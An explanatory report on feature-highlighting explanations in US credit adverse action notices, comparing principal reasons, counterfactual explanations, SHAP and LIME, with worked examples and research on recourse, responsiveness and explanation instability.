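# Explanations That Highlight Features: How They Mislead, and Whether to Give Them Only to People Who Have Recourse

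## What is a feature-highlighting explanation, and what is it meant to do for the person?

A lender in the United States that refuses someone a loan must send that person a letter stating its main reasons, usually about four. For an applicant who has fallen behind on credit cards, the reasons might be too many recent delinquencies (missed payments) on credit card accounts, excessive credit utilization (the applicant is already using most of their available credit), excessive unsecured balances, and a recent bankruptcy. Lawyers call the letter an adverse action notice and the main reasons the principal reasons. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act, both federal statutes, require the letter.

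The refusal often comes from a statistical model, which takes in facts about the applicant, known as features, and predicts how likely the applicant is to default. A machine-learning model may use hundreds of features, too many for a letter, so the lender picks out a few. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, named the result a feature-highlighting explanation, which points the person to "specific features in the model that matter to the individual decision". Companies and agencies also use models to decide about jobs and public services, and Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, note that the European Union's AI Act now grants a right to explanation in domains it classes as high-risk. But US lenders have been writing these letters for half a century, and most of the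 evidence concerns them.

### Principal reasons and counterfactual explanations

The definition doesn't specify what makes a feature "matter", and Barocas and colleagues describe two answers. US credit law uses principal reasons, a typical one being "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested." Counterfactual explanations, which come from computer science, state what would have had to differ for the decision to change, as in "Had you earned $5,000 more, your request for credit would have been approved." This counterfactual gives a direction and an amount, but a principal reason need not include either. A lender may write "length of residence" and leave the applicant to work out whether the residence was too short.

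Principal-reason and counterfactual explanations also start from different points of comparison. Official guidance suggests that lenders find principal reasons by comparing the applicant with the average applicant who only just passed, or with the average of all applicants. The lender then lists in the letter the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below that average. A counterfactual explanation starts from the decision boundary, the line between refusal and approval, and gives the smallest change that would move the applicant across it.

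Suppose a lender adds up points and approves anyone who reaches 100, and an applicant scores 95. Compared with the average applicant who scored exactly 100, she loses 35 points for a past bankruptcy and 10 for her income, and gains 40 on everything else. The principal reason for her refusal is the bankruptcy, which lost her the most points. An equally true counterfactual explanation would cite her income, because a raise worth five points would get her the loan.

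Barocas and colleagues connect the two kinds of explanation with different ideas of what the lender owes the applicant. Principal reasons justify the decision, on the view that she deserves to know what counted against her whether or not she can do anything about it. A counterfactual explanation gives her practical guidance. An applicant who gets only the counterfactual may never learn that a bankruptcy counted heavily against her, and one who gets only the principal reasons may not learn that a modest raise would have been enough for approval. The mathematics doesn't determine which kind to give, and Barocas and colleagues observe that people rarely discuss the choice or even notice that they are making one.

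### From the model to the letter

The lender scores the features with a feature attribution method, which estimates how much each feature contributed to one prediction, and then turns the top four into sentences. The two best-known methods are SHAP and LIME. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, which averages a feature's contribution over the possible combinations of the other features. LIME runs the model on many inputs similar to the applicant's and fits a much simpler model, usually a linear one, to the outputs.

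A fuller account of the process is in FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which the nonprofit research organisation FinRegLab drew up with a group of banks. Before scoring anything, the lender chooses a reference group, and many lenders choose approved applicants, since the letter is supposed to explain a denial. Each score then measures how much a feature contributes to the gap between this applicant and that group. The lender also decides in advance which features belong under which reason code, a stock phrase such as "credit utilization too high". FinRegLab works through an applicant with these scores:

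| Feature | Applicant's value | Shapley value | Reason code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank card delinquencies, last 30 days | 2 | 0.20 | Too many recent card delinquencies |
| Retail card delinquencies, last 30 days | 1 | 0.20 | Too many recent card delinquencies |
| Bank card delinquencies, last 90 days | 6 | 0.15 | Too many recent card delinquencies |
| Retail card delinquencies, last 90 days | 3 | 0.15 | Too many recent card delinquencies |
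| Revolving utilization today | 101% | 0.10 | Credit utilization too high |
| Total unsecured credit outstanding | $124,058 | 0.10 | Unsecured balances too high |
| Bankruptcies, last 5 years | 1 | 0.10 | Recent bankruptcies |
| Average utilization, last 6 months | 99% | 0.10 | Credit utilization too high |

If the lender took the top four rows, the applicant would get four versions of the same reason, card delinquencies, and no mention of the bankruptcy. Many lenders therefore add up the scores under each reason code first. This is valid for Shapley values but not necessarily for scores from other methods. Card delinquencies then come to 0.7, utilization to 0.2, and unsecured balances and bankruptcies to 0.1 each. The result is the letter described at the start.

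Turning scores into reason codes takes a good deal of judgment. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a study by FinRegLab with economists at Stanford, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) treat the scoring as an almost entirely technical problem, but say the step from scores to reason codes depends on what each lender thinks it should disclose. They also ask how much information survives when a lender reduces 100, 1,000 or 10,000 features to four phrases.

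It is uncertain how many lenders work this way. In 2019 Barocas and colleagues found it "entirely unclear" how firms put different features on a common scale when choosing principal reasons, and doubted whether firms used the methods in the official guidance at all. Cheon and colleagues say much more confidently that companies typically use methods "such as SHAP and LIME". They cite the study by Blattner and colleagues, but that study mainly tested tools from technology companies that sell to lenders. Five of those companies supplied tools for identifying the four drivers of a refusal. Four of the tools used SHAP and one used LIME.

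The 2026 framework is closer to direct evidence, because it reflects what large banks report about their own practice. According to FinRegLab, lenders have increasingly shifted to Shapley values, including the estimators in the SHAP software. They use LIME less than before, partly as a baseline for judging other tools. Lenders with neural networks tend to use the related Integrated Gradients technique, and some lenders instead constrain their models so that people can read them directly. Zest AI, which supplies lenders with underwriting models, also describes its own method of finding reasons as Shapley-based in *Model Explainability* (2025). These sources don't cover all lenders, and large banks and vendors may not be typical. Still, the claim about SHAP looks sound and the claim about LIME looks dated, so experimental results on SHAP deserve more weight as a guide to the letters people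 now receive.

### Three purposes and one list

FinRegLab and Cheon and colleagues describe much the same three purposes for the letters. The first is to expose discrimination. A lender that must give its reasons in writing will find it harder to reject people for their race or sex, and regulators or advocacy groups can use the letters to decide where to investigate. The second is to let people correct errors. Someone whose letter cites a default on a student loan they never had knows that the file is wrong and can dispute it. The third is to show people how to do better next time. Barocas and colleagues quote the legislative history of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which expected rejected applicants to learn "where and how their credit status is deficient".

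A reason can serve one of these purposes and fail another. If the applicant in the letter above never went bankrupt, the line about bankruptcy may be the most valuable thing in the letter. If she did, the bankruptcy will stay on her credit report for several years and she can do nothing about it now. The wording of a reason can also suit one purpose better than another. FinRegLab gives the example of "90-day delinquencies on mortgage loans", which is precise enough for a person to spot a mistake but may be poor advice, since some readers will prioritize their mortgage and fall behind on other debts, which would hurt their score about as much.

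A list of easily changed features may be excellent guidance and still hide what drove the decision. Barocas and colleagues warn that counterfactual explanations might conceal that a refusal depended largely on a characteristic such as race, and might leave people believing that they controlled the outcome.

Blattner and colleagues measured how far the purposes diverge. They took 3,000 credit card applicants whom a model would have rejected and asked the technology companies to name four drivers of each rejection and to find a feasible path to approval within twelve months. For roughly 35% of the applicants, the drivers and the path had no feature in common. The figure ranged from 25% to 37% across four types of model, and for three of the four the typical overlap was a single feature. These results probably overstate the divergence somewhat, because the researchers did not check whether different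 features were closely related, such as utilization today and average utilization over six months. Also, not every proposed path led to approval. But even with a generous allowance for both problems, a lender that sends one short list often has to choose which purpose to serve.

### Features a person can change, and features that would change the decision

Recourse is a person's ability to obtain the desired decision next time by changing features within their power. An immutable feature is one the person cannot change, such as age. An actionable feature is one that people can in principle change, such as credit utilization, which falls when they pay down their cards. Responsiveness is a stricter condition. A feature is responsive for a particular person if at least one feasible change to it would yield the desired decision. Whether a feature is actionable depends on the world outside the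 model, but responsiveness also depends on the model and the rest of the person's file, so the same feature can be responsive for one applicant and not for another.

Whether a person can change a feature depends partly on how much time they have. Blattner and colleagues asked which features a person could change within twelve months, and a record of past defaults is almost impossible to change in that time. It may change over eight years, since a default generally stops counting after seven.

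Cheon and colleagues give an example of how an actionable feature can fail to be responsive. They trained a model on a public credit dataset and picked one person whom it refused. The four features with the highest SHAP scores were history of late payment, credit utilization, age and number of dependents. They class all of these except credit utilization as immutable. The person could lower their credit utilization, but no level within reach would have turned the refusal into an approval. Cheon and colleagues call each of the four a reason without recourse, meaning a feature that an explanation names although changing it would not bring the desired decision. The person did have recourse, because a change in either their monthly income or whether they held multiple credit lines could have secured approval, but neither feature was among SHAP's top four.

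This can happen even when the arithmetic is correct. Suppose an applicant to the lender that approves at 100 points is 25 points short. Clearing her card balances would gain her 15 points, and the largest raise she could hope for would gain her 12. Both features are actionable and both hold her score down, but neither is responsive, because neither change is enough alone. She has joint recourse, meaning she can get the loan only by changing two or more features together. If she were 10 points short, either change would be enough, and she would have single-feature recourse. If she were 40 points short and could change nothing else, she would have a fixed prediction, which is one that no change open to the person would alter.

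Cheon and colleagues propose that lenders name only responsive features in explanations and rank them by the share of feasible changes to each that would succeed. A person with no responsive feature would not get the usual list. If the prediction is fixed, they suggest that the lender withhold the explanation and notify developers or regulators. If the person has joint recourse, they suggest adding a warning that the features do not work independently.

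For the person in their example, the new list would consist of monthly income and multiple credit lines. It is better guidance than the old list, but it no longer contains age, which is a protected characteristic under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and which anyone looking for discrimination would want to see. A person with a fixed prediction would receive no list, and so would have no reasons to check for errors. Cheon and colleagues nevertheless write that their approach "offers stronger protections" for consumers, in part because it provides explanations only to individuals with recourse. This report tests the claim that this policy, the recourse-only rule, protects people better than giving everyone a list.

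## How can a method name important features that would not change the decision?

A lender that uses SHAP to pick its reasons measures what sets the applicant apart from other people. But the applicant wants to know what the model would do if she changed one feature and kept the rest of her file the same. The two answers often coincide, which is why a list of high-scoring features looks like advice, but they can differ even in a model with only two features.

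### The Shapley value and the background population

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published a formula for dividing the gains from a joint effort among the people who took part. SHAP applies it to a prediction, with the features as the participants. If a model f uses d features, the score of feature i for an applicant x is

$$\phi_i(x)=\sum_{S\subseteq [d]\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

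In this sum, S is a set of features other than i, and v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S take the applicant's values and all other features take somebody else's:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{Z}\bigl[f(x_S,\,Z_{\text{rest}})\bigr]$$

The somebody else, Z, is a person drawn at random from a background population, which is the lender's reference group.

The formula can be read as a procedure that starts with a person from the background and replaces their feature values with the applicant's, one at a time, in random order. Each replacement may change the model's output. The score of feature i is the average change when its value is replaced, taken over all background people and all orders. The fraction in the formula is the probability that the features replaced before i are exactly those in S.

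Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, stress that the background is part of the definition of what SHAP measures. Two lenders that use the same model with different backgrounds compute different quantities, and both can do so correctly.

Shapley values are popular partly because they have four properties that, according to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), no other attribution method combines. The scores add up to the difference between the applicant's prediction and the background average. Features that contribute equally get equal scores. If a model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs. A feature that the model ignores gets a score of zero, but only in the version given above, interventional SHAP, which fills in the missing features without regard to how they correlate with the others.

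The guarantee about zero holds in only one direction. Cheon and colleagues state the converse, that if a feature has a score of zero, the person could change that feature arbitrarily without changing the prediction. That doesn't follow, and the example below includes a case where it is false.

### LIME's local surrogate

LIME fits a linear model, called the local surrogate, to the outputs for similar applicants and uses its coefficients as the scores. It does not compare the applicant with a background population. The fitting usually includes a penalty that keeps the coefficients small. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) tested a version that draws 100 artificial applicants from a bell curve centred on the real one. These coefficients are closer to what the applicant wants, since they describe how the output changes around her. But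 a linear surrogate cannot express a rule such as "savings help only people under 60", and someone has to decide how similar the other applicants must be.

### An example with age and savings

Cheon and colleagues describe a lender that knows only whether each of 160 people is 60 or over and whether they have savings of at least 60K. The most accurate model approves a group if most of its members repaid.

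| Group | People | Repaid | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60, without the savings | 50 | 10 | Refuse |
| Under 60, with the savings | 40 | 30 | Approve |
| 60 or over, without the savings | 30 | 10 | Refuse |
| 60 or over, with the savings | 40 | 10 | Refuse |

Nobody aged 60 or over can get this loan, however much they save. Cheon and colleagues don't give SHAP scores for the example, but it is small enough to calculate them by hand. If we count an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0, and use all 160 people as the background, the average output is 40/160, or 0.25.

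An applicant who is over 60 and lacks the savings gets an output of 0, so her two scores must add up to −0.25. If we first give everyone in the background her age, the model refuses them all and the average output falls from 0.25 to 0. Giving them her savings as well then changes nothing. If we start with savings instead, the average output again falls to 0, and changing their ages then has no effect. Each feature accounts for the whole drop in one order and none of it in the other, so each gets the average of the two, −0.125.

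Another applicant is under 60 and also lacks the savings. If we overwrite age first, everyone becomes under 60, the model approves the 80 people who have savings, and the output rises from 0.25 to 0.5. Overwriting savings then lowers it to 0. If we overwrite savings first, the output falls from 0.25 to 0, and overwriting age then changes nothing. Averaged over the two orders, age scores (0.25 + 0)/2 = +0.125 and savings score (−0.5 − 0.25)/2 = −0.375.

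Savings count against both applicants, but only the younger one could get the loan by saving more. The older applicant's −0.125 comes entirely from the order in which savings go first. That step takes savings away from 40 younger people, who would then lose their loans, so it shows how savings affect them, not her. Her own position is described by the step where age has already been set to hers, and there savings make no difference.

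The same thing happens with more features. The formula has one term for each possible set S, and only one of them keeps all the applicant's other features at their real values. For a model that outputs just "approve" or "refuse", the size of this term is the share of background people whose value for the feature would get her approved. That is close to what she needs to know if she is looking for recourse, though she may be unable to reach those values. But with d features, this term has a weight of only 1/d, which is half the total weight with two features and one per cent with a hundred. The other terms are calculated from hybrids that also replace some or all of her other features with somebody else's.

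### Deleting immutable features from the list

SHAP can name immutable features, such as age. An apparent remedy is to leave them out of the explanation. Lenders would score all the features as before, set the score of every immutable feature to zero, and list the highest-scoring features that remain. Cheon and colleagues call such methods action-aware and describe the idea behind them as a common belief.

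Before deletion, the older applicant's letter would give two reasons, her age and her savings. The younger applicant's letter would give only savings, because her age counted in her favour. After deletion, both letters give insufficient savings as the only reason, which is good advice for the younger applicant but useless to the older one. The older applicant has also lost the only information that might have warned her not to bother, so a letter that was partly misleading about how to get the loan is now wholly misleading.

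The remedy fails because it is based only on what people in general can change. Savings are actionable because people can increase them, so they stay on the list. Whether they are responsive for this applicant depends on what the model would decide for a 60-year-old who has savings, and the deletion step never runs the model to check.

The filter does less harm to people over 60 who already have the savings. Their scores are about −0.41 for age and +0.16 for savings, so once the filter deletes age, the lender has no reason left to give, and somebody may notice that something is wrong.

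Deletion can still improve a list. In the credit example from the previous section, it would remove three of SHAP's four reasons, and monthly income or multiple credit lines might replace them. Credit utilization would then head the list, though it would not have helped that person. In the lending experiments by Cheon and colleagues, deletion generally raised the share of lists with at least one responsive feature, but many lists still had none.

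### What Bilodeau and colleagues proved

A constructed two-feature model can't show how general the problem is. Bilodeau and colleagues (*PNAS*, 2024) studied what one can infer about a model's behaviour from attribution scores alone.

In their set-up, someone sees a person's scores and has to choose between two hypotheses about what the model does when one feature moves within a certain range and the others stay fixed. One hypothesis might be that more savings raise the output, and the other that they lower it. Any rule for choosing has two success rates, one for each hypothesis, and Bilodeau and colleagues take each rate over the models that are hardest for the rule. Tossing a coin succeeds half the time either way, and always choosing the first hypothesis succeeds 100% of the time when it is true and never when it is false. In both cases the two rates add up to one. The theorem states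 that a rule based on the scores can do no better. In the language of hypothesis testing,

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

It applies to every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the background average. A method is linear if, when the model adds together a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which many lenders with neural networks use.

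With a single feature, completeness fixes the score at the prediction minus the background average. Two models can give the applicant the same prediction and have the same average while one slopes upward at her position and the other slopes downward. Their scores are then identical, so the slope can't be inferred from the score. With more features, any behaviour near the applicant can still occur with any score. The proof leaves the model unchanged near her and changes it farther away, where some of the background lies, until it produces the chosen score.

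The theorem needs several conditions:

- The feature must be able to vary over a range around the applicant's value, and the background must include values outside the range in question. Bilodeau and colleagues prove the result for continuous features and say that the proof would extend to discrete ones with more than a few values. The yes/no features in the savings example fall outside it.
- The kind of model must be flexible enough to bend in this way. Ordinary neural networks are. Linear models are not, and for them the scores do reveal the direction in which each feature pushes.
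- The method must be complete, so the theorem does not cover LIME.

Even with a linear model, knowing which direction to change a feature is necessary for recourse but not sufficient. An applicant who is 25 points short at a lender that adds up points can learn from her feature scores that clearing her card balances would help, but not that it would gain her only 15 points.

A more serious limit is that the theorem concerns the worst case. It shows that misleading models exist for any rule one might use, but not how often a real lender's model is one of them. For a family of very simple one-feature curves with a randomly chosen coefficient, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the sign of the score disagrees with the true direction between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, one of them about credit approval, and tested whether the scores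 could predict if raising a feature slightly would give a higher output than lowering it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on the five datasets that were tables rather than images.

The experiments used mostly small networks, with only 20 examples per network, and did not include the boosted trees that are common in lending. They are good evidence that SHAP is a poor guide to direction in neural networks, but weaker evidence about lenders' models in general.

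Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times on altered versions of the person's file. For a task with ten features and a smoothly varying model, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the cases where a 5% change in a feature moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. A lender can do this because it has its own model. Responsiveness scores use the same idea but include only altered files that the person could actually reach.

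### Later theory

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) extend the theory to decision trees. They call an explanation informative if it rules out at least one pattern of predictions for other people that the applicant's own prediction left possible. They prove that SHAP fails even this weak test if we know only that the model is a decision tree, but passes if we also know a limit on the tree's depth. The proof assumes exact SHAP values, so computing them more accurately would not help.

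Lenders limit the depth of their trees, but a boosted model adds up many shallow trees, which together can amount to one very deep tree. Few applicants know anything about the depth limit or the boosting. Günther and colleagues say that explanations can still be useful for exploring data or finding bugs, and that an informative explanation may not be helpful.

They also show that counterfactual explanations have a similar weakness. Practical search methods cannot guarantee finding the closest counterfactual, and without that guarantee, a counterfactual reveals the decision only at a single point, not at nearby ones. This matters less to someone who can reach exactly that point than to someone who will only get near it.

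Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) identify another obstacle in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*. They prove that for some continuous models, no attribution method can both point everyone who has recourse towards it and avoid sudden jumps in advice between similar people. Suppose a model approves low and high values of a feature and refuses those in between. Refused people near the lower end need to go down, and those near the upper end need to go up. If the advice changes gradually from "down" to "up", it must be "neither" at some point, even though everyone there can reach an approval. A simple quadratic curve is enough to cause this conflict. Giving people several options instead of one can avoid it. Linear models and some others don't have the problem.

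### Different backgrounds, methods and runs

Barocas and colleagues quote two comparison groups from the official US guidance, and these amount to two different backgrounds for SHAP. Changing the background in the age-and-savings example gives the following scores.

| Background | Older applicant: age | Older applicant: savings | Younger applicant: age | Younger applicant: savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
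| All 160 people | −0.125 | −0.125 | +0.125 | −0.375 |
| The 40 people approved | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| The 70 people aged 60 or over | 0 | 0 | +0.29 | −0.29 |
| The 80 people without savings | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Age and savings get the same score for the older applicant whatever background is used, because either feature alone is enough to refuse her. Each score is minus half the share of the background that the model approves, so her savings appear as a reason whenever that share is above zero. When the background consists of people her own age, both scores are zero, which is correct because the model refuses them too and there is no difference in outcome to explain.

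The last row shows the exception to the rule about zero. The younger applicant's savings get a score of zero, even though having savings would get her the loan. She has none, and neither do the people she is compared with, so savings can't explain a difference between her and them.

Different methods can disagree even when each is working properly. If LIME gives equal weight to all four possible applicants and uses no penalty, its best-fitting surrogate has coefficients of +0.5 for savings and −0.5 for age, so LIME, like SHAP, would list the older applicant's savings as a reason for her refusal. If LIME uses only files that differ from hers in at most one feature, the model refuses all of them and both coefficients are zero. The same restriction gives the younger applicant coefficients of 1 for savings and 0 for age. In this example, LIME with a narrow neighbourhood correctly indicates recourse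 for both people, and SHAP does not.

LIME is not clearly the better choice for lenders. The width of its neighbourhood is much harder to choose when there are hundreds of features, and in the lending experiments by Cheon and colleagues, its lists were often less likely than SHAP's to contain a responsive feature. Günther and colleagues, summarizing earlier studies, report that different explanation algorithms tend to give widely different results. It is not possible to tell from the scores alone which list a particular person should act on.

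SHAP can also give different explanations for the same decision. Exact Shapley values take too long to compute for most models, so the software estimates them, often from a sample of about 100 background people. Hwang and colleagues reran SHAP on the same model and people with new background samples. In their opening example, a loan applicant's top three features were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in one run, and savings, checking account and credit history in the next.

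That is an extreme case. With one type of neural network on a large credit dataset, the top feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between runs. On a smaller credit dataset, the usual top feature ranked first in about 96% of runs. Condensing the background into a few typical people made the lists steadier. But on the large dataset, the top three features computed this way often differed substantially from those computed with the full background, so a steady list may just reflect a different comparison.

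Retraining a model can also change which features rank as most important. When features carry much the same information, such as income and the ratio of debt to income, two equally accurate models may rely on different ones. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, give a computer-checked proof that no ranking can at once reflect each model accurately, stay the same across retrained models, and order every pair of such features. They suggest averaging importance scores over at least 25 models and reporting ties.

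They also argue that a lender's adverse action notice could change just because the model was trained with a different random seed. The theorem concerns a feature's importance across all applicants, so it doesn't establish this for any one notice. And if the lender did replace its model, a different reason might be the accurate one.

### What counted against the person

None of these results shows that SHAP calculates the wrong thing. Caraker and colleagues say it computes Shapley values correctly for each model. SHAP's defenders can reply that a principal reason is meant to justify the decision, not to advise the applicant. The factors given as principal reasons are often severe deficiencies that the applicant cannot fix quickly.

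By this standard, the older applicant's original letter is good. The model refuses everyone without savings and everyone over 60. Because her lack of savings and her age were each enough for a refusal, they get equal scores.

Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, separate explanations of why a decision was made from explanations of why it wasn't a different one. They call part of a person's file a necessary reason if changing only that part is certain to change the decision. In this example, by that definition, the younger applicant's necessary reason is her savings. For the older applicant, neither feature is a necessary reason by itself, and only the pair is.

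Amgoud and Cooper also prove that no method can find a necessary reason for every person under every model. If the lender must always give reasons, some will not be necessary reasons, even before anyone considers which features people can change.

SHAP also has a mixed record at identifying what counted against someone. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) compares SHAP scores with a logical test, under which a feature is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of values that guarantees the prediction. Both of the older applicant's features are relevant by this test. The younger applicant's age is not, because her lack of savings guarantees a refusal at any age, yet its SHAP score is +0.125 when the whole population is the background. That does no harm here, because a lender would leave a positive score out of the letter. But the paper also reports that even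 exact SHAP scores would mislead people for arbitrarily many models. The defence therefore works only for particular models and backgrounds, and a lender that relies on it should at least tell applicants whom it compared them with.

A correct account of what counted against someone also doesn't necessarily equip them to challenge it. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) finds that LIME and counterfactual explanations are of limited use for contesting a decision. It gives the example of a person whose loan application failed because many people in their neighbourhood default. That person may have good grounds to object, but their success depends on a negotiation about what the lender should be allowed to consider.

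Even so, the older applicant could not object to an age limit without knowing that her age had counted. If the lender leaves age out of her letter because she can't change it, she learns only half of the true explanation and is no closer to getting the loan.

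## What can go wrong when the named feature is one the person can change?

A refused applicant whose letter cites high credit utilization will probably try to pay down her cards. She assumes that lower is better, that she can change this one number without changing anything else in her file, that the lender will use the same model when she reapplies, and that no other reason would have been enough to refuse her. Any of these assumptions can be wrong, even if the reason is true and she can act on it.

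### Direction and amount

A principal reason does not have to include a direction or an amount. This does little harm if the model is monotonic, meaning that a change in the expected direction never hurts. Most people can guess that they should earn more and owe less.

But a model trained on data can learn stranger patterns. Barocas and colleagues imagine one that favours applicants with two to four years in their current job over those with five or more. An applicant with six years who reads "length of employment" would naturally conclude that she should stay in her job. Even a precise target may not help her much, because people usually change their finances gradually and without exact control. They may stop short of the target or overshoot it, and if the model isn't monotonic, either could leave them worse off than before.

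Cheon and colleagues looked for such patterns in a case study of givemecredit, a public dataset of 120,268 borrowers that records who fell seriously behind on a debt within two years. Their main experiments had reduced amounts such as income to yes/no features, but here they kept the actual amounts. They trained a model with XGBoost, a popular program for building boosted trees, and it refused 23,459 people. For each feature the person could change, they drew 500 feasible changes at random and checked the model's decision on each. If all 500 fail, one can be 99% confident that no more than about 1% of feasible changes would succeed.

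One applicant was using 99% of their available credit. The model would approve this person at any utilization below 50.4% or between 65.1% and 67.7%. Paying the cards down to 66% would therefore secure the loan, but paying them down further to 55% would lose it. Another applicant had a monthly income of 4,100 and could get the loan through a change in income only if it fell by at least 581.

SHAP named monthly income in 48.1% of its explanations. In 20.6% of those, the person could have got the loan by changing their income alone. In 10.7% of cases, only a decrease in income would have worked. If the 20.6% and the 10.7% have the same base, which is unclear from the paper, about half of the people who could have got the loan this way would have had to earn less.

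Cheon and colleagues then counted the features that were responsive, monotonic (every value past some threshold succeeds) and intuitive (changes succeed in the direction people would expect). Fewer than 7% of the SHAP and LIME explanations named any such feature, and none named only such features.

These figures may not reflect rates for real lenders. Barocas and colleagues thought it unrealistic that a lender's model would learn, or be allowed to learn, to reward a lower income. The XGBoost model had no constraint to prevent this, and it fitted its training data much better than new data (an AUC, or ranking accuracy, of 0.937 against 0.830), so some of its odd behaviour is probably noise. The feasible ranges were also very wide. Utilization, which should rarely exceed 1, could reach 50,708, and monthly income could reach about three million. If the 500 sampled values were spread evenly over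 these ranges, as the description of the method suggests, a person could reach hardly any of them, and the study could have missed changes that work. The 23,459 people also include some whom no single change would help, so even an ideal list would have fallen short of 100%.

Naming only responsive features, as proposed, could still mislead one of the two applicants. A responsiveness score counts successful changes in either direction, so monthly income could be listed for the applicant who has to earn less. That applicant would then get a letter that lists "monthly income" as a supposedly useful reason, and would try to earn more.

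Cheon and colleagues recognize this and suggest two remedies. The lender can use a model that is monotonic by design, such as logistic regression. Or it can keep its model and name only features that pass all three tests. If a person has no such features, the lender can name weaker ones along with the thresholds the person has to meet, but a reason with a direction and a threshold is already close to a counterfactual explanation.

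Even then, someone has to decide which outcome counts as success. Lenders set interest rates as well as approving or denying loans, and Barocas and colleagues describe a careful borrower who would accept a loan only at a low rate. If the lender tells her that a higher income would get her a loan, she may not realize that the loan would be expensive, and she doesn't learn what it would take to get a lower rate.

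### Actions with side effects

An applicant can't directly change a number in a lender's file. To raise her income, she has to find a better-paid job, ask for a raise or work longer hours. Barocas and colleagues show how much this choice can matter when the model also uses length of employment, because a new job resets that to zero.

Suppose the lender that approves at 100 points gives one point for every $1,000 of income and two for every year in the current job. It refuses an applicant who has 95 points and has been in her job for four years, and tells her, correctly, that earning $5,000 more would be enough. If she gets the $5,000 by changing jobs, she gains five points but loses eight, which leaves her with 92. The new job would have to pay $13,000 more for her to be approved. If she stays in her job and gets a raise a year later, the extra year adds two points, so a $3,000 raise is enough.

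The lender's advice was true provided that everything else stayed the same. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, and they make this condition part of the definition. They concede that unanticipated links between features can undermine the advice, and give the example of a rise in income that comes from a change of career. Describing changes to several features at once can reduce the problem. But they think it is extremely difficult to build an accurate causal model of how people's features affect one another and explain it to a lay audience, and that counterfactual explanations can be useful without one.

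The applicant may not know that her length of employment counted. A list of what to change normally omits what to leave alone, and Barocas and colleagues warn that people will change undisclosed features while pursuing other goals. Someone who wants a new job for its health insurance is unlikely to turn it down for the sake of a credit application, particularly if nobody has told her that changing jobs could affect the application.

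Time also matters. An applicant might be able to qualify either by earning $5,000 more or by staying in her job for another six months. If a raise would take six months of gruelling work, she should wait. If she needs the money now and can move straight into a better-paid job, income is the more useful feature to name, as long as the higher pay makes up for the lost tenure. The lender doesn't know which situation she is in. It usually decides which change is "smaller" from the spread of values in its data, so one lender might treat a year in the job as equivalent to $5,000 of income and a competitor to $10,000. The two could then name different features to the same person without either considering which change is easier for her.

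Responsiveness scores can account for side effects if somebody writes them into the actionability constraints. Cheon and colleagues give the example of a person who lengthens their account history and also gets older. That effect is certain, whereas the effect of a higher income on length of employment depends on how the person obtains it. They say their method could also handle probable effects, but admit that such assumptions are hard to check for an individual. Until that problem is solved, income can have a high score for an applicant who will still be rejected because of the way she raises it.

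### How long advice stays valid

Lenders routinely retrain their credit models because the economy and people's borrowing habits change. An applicant may spend a year doing what the letter suggested and then face a different model. Barocas and colleagues report that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell responded by arguing that the law should treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise. If the person made the recommended changes, the lender would have to grant the credit, even if the model had since changed.

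Wachter and colleagues make a more modest claim about future decisions. They write that advice is useful where models change little or where the company has "artificially frozen" the model for that individual. They add that companies could agree by contract to grant the outcome if the person meets the terms within a specified period.

Either version would protect applicants against retraining, but wouldn't automatically help the applicant who changed jobs, since the lender could reply that she had not kept everything else the same. A promise also needs specific terms, such as approval if income rises by $5,000, and a letter that lists only "income" has none. The lender would also carry the risk of any bad news since the first decision, such as a recession in the applicant's industry, so it would probably want the promise to expire soon.

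Advice can stop working even if the model stays the same, because people's circumstances change. If someone's finances are getting steadily worse, an improvement that would be enough today will be too small by the time they have made it. De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) simulated this in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, giving advice to 250 refused people and checking whether it still worked when they acted on it later. They tested methods that build in a safety margin, for instance by asking for $1,000 more income when $100 would do. The stronger the trend, the more often the advice had failed by the fiftieth time step. They also prove that for any fixed margin, some combination of trend and delay will make it too small. Without a trend, advice based on the average effect for similar people stays valid.

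De Toni and colleagues propose forecasting the person's circumstances at the date when they expect to finish and giving advice that will work then, which requires a reasonably good forecast. They reject the simpler option of issuing new advice when the person comes back, because the new advice also takes time to carry out and may be out of date by the time the person finishes. That problem is serious for a university degree and much smaller for paying down a credit card.

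Advice can also stop working because many people follow it. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, describe a company that screens applicants for programming jobs. Its model has learned that good candidates tend to have either a master's degree or a lot of activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. If the company recommends more GitHub activity, many applicants will use a tool that generates it automatically. The activity then no longer indicates skill, so the retrained model gives it no weight and the company rejects the applicants again.

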